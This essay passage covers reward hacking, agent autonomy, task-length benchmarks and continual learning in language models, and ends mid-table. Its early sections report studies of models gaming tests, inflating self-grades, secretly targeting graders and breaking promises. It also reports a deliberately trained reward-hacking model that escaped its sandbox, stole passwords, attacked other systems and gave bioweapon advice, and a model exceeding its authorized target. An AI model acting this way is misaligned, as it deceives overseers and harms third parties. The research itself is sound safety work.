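A CoinRun agent has no concept of reward, but a language model may have learned that a program will grade its answer and even how such programs usually work. This makes reward hacking easier, since a model that has learned about tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem.

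Coding problems with no honest solution give a simple measure of this, because any pass is a cheat. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published test results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of such problems in one version of the test and 20.0% in another. Both rates were the lowest of any model compared. They are weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

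A model can learn to exploit a reward without having a concept of reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a setup where the model writes an answer, grades it from 0 to 1 and receives that grade as its reward. If its answers deserve 0.7 on average, honest grading yields an average reward of 0.7, while always writing 1 yields the maximum. The models in the experiments inflated their grades, as this calculation predicts. But training would strengthen the habit of writing 1 whether or not the models understood why it increased their reward.

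*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. A model that has learned to hack its reward by skipping difficult tests may be following a narrow habit. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader wants, so it may behave well if it believes the grader wants good behaviour.

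To test for reward-seeking, the team changed those beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks about whether to use list comprehensions or ordinary loops in Python. In the first copy's texts, graders rewarded comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership preferred loops; the second copy's texts reversed this. The team then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often they used comprehensions. If the first copy used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

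Both copies read about both styles, and only the preferences were swapped. Training on only one set of articles would give weaker evidence, because the model might use comprehensions just from having read about them so often. As a check, the team applied the method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The reward-hacking version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

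The team also tested saved versions from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the influence of the other authorities changed little. Honesty showed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The late version's choice to keep or break its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

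One case comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. A user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered "4". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports tests designed to bring out such behaviour. Two versions from the o3 line reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of attempts, and their final actions targeted it in 39–42%, so they sometimes targeted the grader without mentioning it.

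These results show that a model's beliefs about the grader can cause its behaviour, which reading its stated reasoning could not establish. They don't prove that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights, and their test can't distinguish between these motives. The results are compatible with Turner's account of how rewards work, but his expectation that trained systems would mostly care about things other than reward looks weaker for language models than for robots that collect rubbish.

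The most extreme example comes from *training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), for which Anthropic deliberately trained a large Claude model with reinforcement learning in 80 environments with known opportunities to cheat. The aim was to see what might happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training and went much further in simulated tests, where it broke out of its restricted computer, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

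Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the same tests, so the training is the likely cause. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed that it was trying hard to satisfy the grader or get a high score, but Qi and colleagues found no sign that it aimed to preserve itself or to get reward beyond the current task. It behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader and no way to earn reward by misbehaving, and standard alignment tests showed little sign of a problem.

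## Autonomy: who decides what happens next

Hacker-Opus could attack other computers because a program carried out the commands it wrote. In an ordinary chat window, the same model could only have described the attack. The two settings differ in the model's autonomy, which is how much it does and decides without a person directing or approving each step.

A system can have autonomy, goals or the ability to learn without having the others. A model trained to fix bugs works towards the same goal, passing tests, whether it can edit files freely or needs a programmer's permission for each edit. Cursor's code-completion model learns from its users in rounds, but it can only suggest code. A thermostat doesn't learn, but it switches the heating on without anyone's approval.

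### What counts as an autonomous agent

Computer scientists were arguing about autonomy long before chatbots could use tools. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, listed four properties that most people had in mind when they called a program an agent:

- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.
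- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing a goal.

The list includes autonomy and the pursuit of goals as separate items but leaves out learning. In a later textbook chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge says that learning is essential in some applications and undesirable in others. An autopilot, for instance, should behave in service as it did when engineers tested it.

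Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted the broadest definition of an autonomous agent that would still exclude ordinary programs. They define it as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on that environment over time. It acts in pursuit of its own agenda, which a designer may have built in, and its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because the payslips it prints don't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits until someone calls it again.

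A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document fails for the same reasons. But Franklin and Graesser thought a spell checker that corrects mistakes as the writer types might well be an agent. Both could use the same dictionary and rules, so the second would be an agent because of how it is connected to the writer's work.

Autonomy in this sense requires hardly any intelligence. Even a thermostat passes the test, as Franklin and Graesser admit. It senses the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and so changes the temperature it senses next.

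### Four hard cases

AlphaZero picks every move in a game without help, and each move affects which positions it faces later. But people decide whether it plays, against whom and under what time limit, so between games it is no more autonomous than the payroll program.

The thermostat is the reverse case. It acts unasked all winter, but it only ever has one decision to make.

A chat assistant without tools chooses every word of its reply and then waits. Its reply usually affects the user's next message, so it influences what it observes later, but only if the user continues the conversation. It is therefore unclear whether the assistant passes Franklin and Graesser's test. The same model can work for hours on one instruction when it runs in a program that lets it use tools.

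| System | Does it act unasked? | What can it decide? | How long does it run without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Heating on or off | Indefinitely |
| AlphaZero | Only on its turn in a game | Any legal move | Until the game ends |
| Chat assistant without tools | No | Any text | One reply |
| The same model with tools | Only once something starts it | Any text, and any action the tools allow | Minutes or hours |

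The "something" in the last row need not be a person. Franklin and Graesser considered a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month. Similarly, a developer can set a timer to start a language model every morning. The model then begins work without being asked, although somebody chose the time and the task.

### From operator to observer

Engineers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea equipment. The better-known levels of driving automation derive from that scale.

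*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels are named after the user's role. The paper's example uses the same model, tools and request at each level to show how the levels differ. The request is for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

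| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports as the user works | The whole plan and every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the work with the user | Can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks which topics to explore | Can give feedback, pause the work and request changes |
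| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision signed off | Can approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Can read the logs and switch the agent off |

An ordinary chat assistant is at level 1, because it acts only when the user calls on it. AlphaZero is close to level 5 during a game, since nobody can advise it between moves.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable model ask before every action or let a simple program run unsupervised. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which grows as an agent gets more tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

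Other scales combine autonomy with capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one that runs from a system that can perform a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight. An agent can't move up that scale without becoming more capable.

Separating autonomy from capability is useful because it shows that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent. The two are hard to keep separate in practice, though, even for Feng and colleagues. They propose testing an agent first on its own and then with increasing help from a user, until it reaches a set success rate. An agent that needs less help gets a higher autonomy level. A weak agent would therefore get a low level however its developer designed it, so the test partly measures capability.

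Approval may also mean little, because users who have stopped paying attention can approve everything, which makes level 4 much like level 5. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that first needs a user's simple approval, and conclude that the risks are similar.

An agent can also take more autonomy than its designers gave it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is authorized to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AlphaZero could not fail such a test because it can only output legal chess moves.

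### The loop that turns a chatbot into an agent

A language model only produces tokens. For it to search the web or edit a file, another program has to read those tokens as a command and carry it out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this program scaffolding. In most current agents it runs a loop like this:

1. The scaffolding builds a context that contains the task, some instructions and a description of each tool.
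2. The model writes text, which may include reasoning and may end with a tool call, such as a search or a command to list some files.
3. The scaffolding recognises the call and checks whether the model has permission to make it. If necessary, it asks the user. Then it runs the tool.
4. It adds the result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text.
5. The loop stops when the model writes an answer without a tool call, when it reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, or when a person interrupts.

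Suppose a user asks for the cheapest train that arrives before a meeting. The model first calls the calendar, which returns a meeting time of eleven. It then calls the timetable, which lists an £18 train arriving at half past eleven and a £25 train arriving at ten. With both results in its context, the model generates an answer recommending the £25 train, and the loop ends. If the user had also asked for a ticket, the next output would have been a call to a booking tool.

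The third step largely sets the level of autonomy. If the scaffolding requires the user's confirmation before it pays for a ticket, the user is an approver. If a developer removes that check, the user becomes an observer, even though the model and its tools haven't changed.

An early and influential version of the loop came from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". They described the language model in the terms of reinforcement learning, as a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) that chooses an action given the context:

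cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each o is an observation and each a is an action. They then enlarged the set of possible actions from A, the actions that the environment accepts, to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. An action from L, called a "thought", has no effect on the environment and returns no observation, but it stays in the context and can influence later actions. For example, the model might write that it still has to find out when a company was founded, and then search for the company.

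In experiments on factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia for a page and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence that contained a certain word, or finish with an answer. The loop ended when the model chose to finish or reached the step limit, which was seven for one set of questions and five for the other.

The model was Google's PaLM, whose 540 billion weights stayed fixed. Yao and colleagues put only a few worked examples in its prompt, six for one set and three for the other. With these examples and a simple program to run the searches, a model trained to continue text chose what to look up and when to stop.

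The loop helped PaLM on some tasks but not all. When PaLM had to judge whether claims were true, it got 60.9% right with the loop and 56.3% when it only reasoned. On questions that required facts from several pages, it did slightly worse with the loop, at 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures on these questions. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without searches and none of those with the loop. With the loop, 23% of failures came from useless search results and 47% from bad reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions.

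Reinforcement learning on such tasks makes a model much better at acting over many steps, but the model still needs the scaffolding to do anything, and without tools even the most capable agent is a chatbot.

### Measuring the length of tasks

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then fits a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the curve is:

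P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model should complete 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty, although many people take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. It adds that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A better agent may also run for less time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

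Even among tasks near a model's 50% horizon, the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

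In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year.

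Outside analysts who checked these numbers trust the trend more than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, rising by 28–47% when people's failed attempts were counted.

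A doubling of the time horizon may also not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold jump in horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than a tenfold jump from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the early growth looks more impressive on the chart than it was.

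Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. The November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

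### How much autonomy agents get, and how well they use it

How long agents run alone in practice also depends on their users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this for Claude Code, its programming agent. In most turns, the agent worked for less than a minute before it stopped. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was fairly smooth even as new models came out, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to leave the agent alone. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that capability alone doesn't determine autonomy.

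New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking every action in advance to watching for problems. Their role doesn't quite match any of the five levels, because they approve almost nothing but can still take control.

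The Remote Labor Index measures how well agents do whole jobs. It tests them on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but the best agent's work is still worse than the professional's on more than half the projects.

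Work inside an organisation appears to be harder still. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One likely reason is that the models lack context. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project, whereas an experienced employee knows a great deal that nobody has written down.

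Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar point with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were converted from a general index of AI capabilities, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The gap is also consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

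### Language models in games and robots

A language model in a loop observes and acts like any other agent, so it can also take on the tasks that made reinforcement learning famous. In ReAct, an early comparison, Yao and colleagues tested PaLM on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Given one or two worked examples, PaLM had success rates 34 and 10 percentage points higher, respectively, than systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning on 1,000 to 100,000 tasks.

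*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the reason given for this success. It found that mixing thoughts with actions contributed little. Performance depended on the worked examples closely resembling the test tasks, and even trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt it.

That explanation works less well for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games designed to be unfamiliar. The player gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and it loses points if it needs many more moves than a person. In 2025 the organisers held a preview contest with a few of the games. StochasticGoose won with a score of about 13%, using a small network that learned during play which actions would change the screen. When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading language models scored below 1%.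 Later that year, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and called the benchmark saturated.

DQN needed weeks of play to learn each Atari game. A language model can work out a new game from what is in its context, without any change to its weights, because it learned so much in earlier training. Practice on similar games during that training may also have helped.

Specialised training still gives a large advantage in a familiar game with clear rules. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning contests, opened its Game Arena with a chess tournament for general-purpose language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. The models could not use a chess engine, and a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. One contestant repeatedly lost this way. Google acknowledged at the time that general-purpose models played far worse than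 specialised chess programs. Newer language models have since done better in the Arena, but AlphaZero was already stronger than any human player in 2017.

The ban on engines matters because, outside such a contest, a language model with a command line can run Stockfish and copy its moves, so it doesn't need to be good at chess.

Language models can also control bodies. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a test in which several models controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but a robot that failed this often would be of little use in a factory.

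Controlling a body is harder than playing a board game partly because the world keeps changing while the agent decides what to do. Wooldridge points out that an ordinary procedure is written on the assumption that nothing relevant changes while it runs, and that an agent in a changing environment can't rely on this. If a language model takes two seconds to choose an action, a falling robot will already be on the floor. In that time, the controller that DeepMind trained for the Swiss tokamak would have set the coil voltages 20,000 times. Many robot designers therefore use a language model to decide what the robot should do next, such as fetch a cup, and a smaller network to move the joints and keep the robot on its feet. The smaller network is often trained by reinforcement learning in simulation.

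## Learning after release: context, memory and changing weights

An agent that has spent hours working with a company's files normally retains nothing from them for its next task, unless somebody has saved text for it to read or changed its weights.

### What happens to a correction

Suppose a teacher asks a chat assistant to plan a school trip, and it suggests visiting the town museum on a Monday. The teacher replies that the museum has been closed on Mondays since March, and the assistant moves the trip to Tuesday. People often confuse five terms for what might happen to this correction.

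- Learning within a context: the model reads the correction with the rest of the conversation, and this changes what it writes next.
- Stored memory: a program saves a note, such as "museum closed on Mondays", and adds it to the context of later conversations.
- Periodic retraining: the developer collects new text, perhaps including this conversation, and trains and releases a new version of the model.
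- Online learning: the correction changes the model's weights while the model is in use.
- Continual learning: the system learns from a long series of such changes without losing what it knew or its ability to learn more.

| | What changes | Who benefits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within a context | Only the text the model reads | This teacher, in this conversation | Until the conversation ends or outgrows what the model can read |
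| Stored memory | A note outside the model | This teacher, or everyone who shares the notes | Until someone deletes or replaces the note |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, in a new version | Everyone who uses that version | Until later training overwrites it |
| Online learning | The weights, during use | Everyone who shares the updated weights | Until later training overwrites it |
| Continual learning | Any of these | Depends on what changes | Through many later corrections |

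Online learning describes when a model's weights change, not how well the model retains what it learns, which is the concern of continual learning. If hourly updates make a model lose what it learned last week, it is learning online but not continually. Continual learning may not require changing the weights at all. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares methods over a series of stages, and between stages a method may change the weights, edit the prompt, write to an external memory or do nothing.

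Abel and colleagues think reinforcement learning has neglected this kind of learning. Researchers usually treat learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a good solution. That suits Go, whose rules stay the same, but a museum can change its opening hours again next year. Abel and colleagues want the field to also study learning as adaptation that never ends.

### Is learning in context really learning?

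The teacher's correction shows only that a model can use a fact someone has just given it. It would be more impressive if a model with fixed weights could use rewards to discover what works.

Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated this in 2022 with a method called algorithm distillation. They trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on many small tasks, such as finding an invisible goal in a dark room, and recorded every observation, action and reward from the first episode to the last. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. To predict well, it had to learn how the agents improved over time. When the goal was in a new place, the transformer explored, found it and returned to it in later episodes, although its weights no longer changed. The context had to span several episodes because a single episode contains little improvement to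 imitate.

Laskin's team trained its network specifically to do this, but ordinary language models can do something similar. In 2025, Kefan Song and colleagues had models answer the same problem repeatedly, with their earlier answers and a numerical score for each in the context. The answers improved over the rounds.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning in context with learning in weights. The team gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, 109 tasks in four settings. In one, it fixed bugs in a single software library, and in another it repaired faulty queries to a single financial database, so what it discovered about the library or database in one task could help in the next. It made 16 attempts at each new task, and the team recorded its success rate before letting it learn from those attempts.

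Without any learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. With earlier attempts and their outcomes in its context, it succeeded 49.4% of the time, a larger gain than any method achieved by changing only the weights. Combining the context with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek's R1, raised the success rate to 51.6%. The outcomes included written feedback, such as how many tests had passed, which gave the agent more information than a reward alone.

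The records of the attempts suggest that context and weight changes affected the agent's behavior differently. When the agent was given past attempts to read, it made fewer lookups and finished sooner, but it often failed to inspect the current task or check its work. Training the weights with GRPO as well restored some of the checking without the extra lookups.

It seems reasonable to say that a network together with its context can learn, because the combination does better after experience than before, and in Laskin's experiment it improved by trial and error. The usual objection is that the improvement doesn't last. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a model can improve its answer when a user's feedback is in the context, but loses the improvement once the feedback is gone. If learning means a lasting change in the network, the network hasn't learned anything.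 But it seems reasonable to treat that loss as a separate problem, which a program can partly solve by saving the text.

Saving text doesn't answer a deeper objection. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, suggests that changing the weights could let a model form new abstractions, not just apply those it already has. An experiment in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support. A model with one billion weights solved none of a small set of visual puzzles when it only had worked examples in its context. It solved all of them after training on variations of those examples, with settings chosen by people. The team had picked puzzles that such training could solve, so the result shows that these cases exist but not how common they are. Larger models are also much better at learning from examples in context.

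### Notes that outlast the conversation

Stored memory can hold lessons as well as facts. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026), a writer program turns an agent's failures in tasks such as customer service into short rules of the form "WHEN situation THEN action". For example, a rule might be "WHEN planning a visit to the town museum THEN avoid Mondays". The rules go into the instructions the agent reads at the start of each task, but some candidate rules must first pass a trial on practice tasks.

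A person can read, correct or delete such a note, which is hard to do with a fact stored in billions of weights. Models also use notes well. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. The model's answers were consistent with the relevant fact 91% of the time when the fact was in its prompt, and 4% of the time when it wasn't.

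As the notes accumulate, there become too many to read before every answer. Ten thousand notes of 30 tokens each, for example, add up to 300,000 tokens. The program therefore has to search for the relevant notes, and if it misses the one about the museum, the assistant will suggest Monday again.

### Forgetting

If a correction were stored in the weights, the model would not have to search for it or read extra text. But training a network on something new can damage what it learned earlier, often badly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

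Training on a new example can make a network forget an old one, even if the network has only two weights. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the network has learned to answer 1 to the input (1, 1) with both weights at 0.5. It then trains on a new example, where the right answer to (1, 0) is −1. Because the second input is 0, training changes only w₁, which falls to −1. The network now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one is −1 + 0.5, or −0.5. Training on both examples together would lead to weights of −1 and 2, which get both right. Mixing old examples into new training is called replay, and it is a standard remedy for forgetting.

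O'Neill and colleagues measured forgetting by training Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another, and then asking it about the first 19. When the training for each fact repeated one sentence in two formats, the final model answered 1% of the questions correctly. When the training used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, the final model answered 46% correctly.

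In a second experiment, the team taught the model one fact and then ten others. The model later answered 8–9% of the questions about the first fact correctly if the team had used repeated sentences for the ten later facts, and 44–48% if it had used varied examples. How the team had taught the first fact made no clear difference. Whether the museum correction survives might therefore depend on how the developer trains next week's corrections.

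A model that seems to have forgotten a fact may still retain part of what it learned. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the sentence stating that fact retained 69% of the increase in log-probability it had gained from the original training.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which is a problem even when forgetting old ones doesn't matter. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues set out to show this systematically in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). Sutton, whose views on goals came up earlier, is a co-author.

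Researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and then moved on to a new pair. ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object give about half a million possible pairs. The tasks don't get harder, so a falling score means the network is learning less well. Networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen at every learning rate the researchers tried, and many did no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

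A second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The network began with five classes and received five more at each stage. It kept training on the old classes too, so forgetting did not affect the results. Its earlier training helped until it had about 40 classes. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100.

Performance declined even more in reinforcement learning. The team trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a policy gradient method also used for RLHF. Every two million steps, they changed the friction of the floor. The robot learned well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

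Most of the units in these networks had become dormant, or almost never active, and the rest had become more alike. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training except that each step also resets a tiny share of the least useful units. The program judges a unit's usefulness by how active it is and how large its outgoing weights are. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero, so it adds nothing to the network's output until it has learned something.

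With this change, the networks kept learning through thousands of ImageNet tasks, and the decline on CIFAR-100 disappeared. The walking robot also needed a small penalty on large weights. That penalty alone helped in many of the experiments. Several popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse.

None of these networks was a language model. Dohare and colleagues explain that a systematic study of large language models would be unaffordable, since a single training run costs millions of dollars. Their results show that standard training can stop working after enough changes, but they don't show how many changes a language model could take. Continual backpropagation also mainly addresses lost plasticity, so a developer might still need another method, such as replay, to prevent forgetting.

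### One model for everyone, and a test for every version

Developers would have practical reasons to freeze the weights even if training never caused forgetting. Millions of people usually share one set of weights, so training on the teacher's correction would affect all of them, even if the teacher was wrong or meant a museum in another town. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* notes that one user message may imply several changes, each appropriate only in some situations, or may give no reliable reason to change anything.

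Giving each user a separate model would avoid this, but a model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to make the changes smaller. The original matrix of weights W stays fixed, and training adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they add 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the number in W. The developer can store a separate pair of these small matrices, called an adapter, for each user or company and load it when needed.

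Every changed model also needs testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning after release is the loss of certification, not the computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews, tests with other software and sometimes approval from outside bodies, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a form of training that provably leaves the released file unchanged. The records would still refer to the right file, but the earlier tests would be weaker evidence about a model that has since learned to behave differently.

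For these reasons, most developers freeze a model and later replace it. In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report on a research seminar, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues write that the prevailing approach is to retrain from scratch as new data arrives. This avoids forgetting, because the old data is still included in training, and loss of plasticity, because the network is new. But retraining is extremely expensive, and the new version may come out after the teacher's pupils have left school.

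### Staying close to the original model

Researchers are looking for ways to change the weights without these side effects. They have tested the methods below only in research, mostly on open models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights. However, a few products, such as Cursor's code completion, already update their models from use.

Reinforcement learning can change a model over thousands of updates without wiping out its other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Some copies learned by imitating example answers, and others by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The copies trained by reward kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated tests, while those trained by imitation could do as well on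 the new task only by losing much more of their older abilities.

The explanation depends on where the training answers come from. Suppose any even number is a correct answer, and the model initially answers 2 with probability 0.4, 4 with probability 0.1 and an odd number with probability 0.5. In reinforcement learning, the model produces 2 four times as often as 4, so training reinforces both in roughly that ratio, and their probabilities end near 0.8 and 0.2. If the model instead imitates examples in which the answer is always 4, it ends up always answering 4. Both trained models are always correct, but the first has a KL divergence from the original of 0.69 and the second 2.30, using the same measure as the RLHF penalty.

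To test this, the team trained a small network on handwritten digits, where any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even number. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot, whichever way it had learned. In the language models the figure was 71%. The team also trained a network to imitate the correct answers closest to what it already did, and it forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Training can therefore limit forgetting without using reward, as long as it keeps the model close to where it started.

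Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this idea where there is no reward, only an example or a document to learn from. Their method makes a model its own teacher:

1. The model answers a question without seeing the example. In this role it is the student.
2. A copy of the model, the teacher, reads the same question with the example in its context. It gives its own probability for each possible token at each point of the student's answer.
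3. The training program changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and the process repeats.

In the museum case, only the teacher copy would read the correction. Suppose the student gives "Monday" a probability of 0.3 and "Tuesday" 0.15, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.6. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the method amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of log(teacher's probability / student's probability). "Tuesday" then gets a reward of log 4, or 1.39, and "Monday" gets −3.40. After enough training, the student should suggest Tuesday without any note.

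They tested this on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. The indirect questions in the table, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depend on the articles without mentioning them.

| Method | Answers with every detail right | Indirect questions right |
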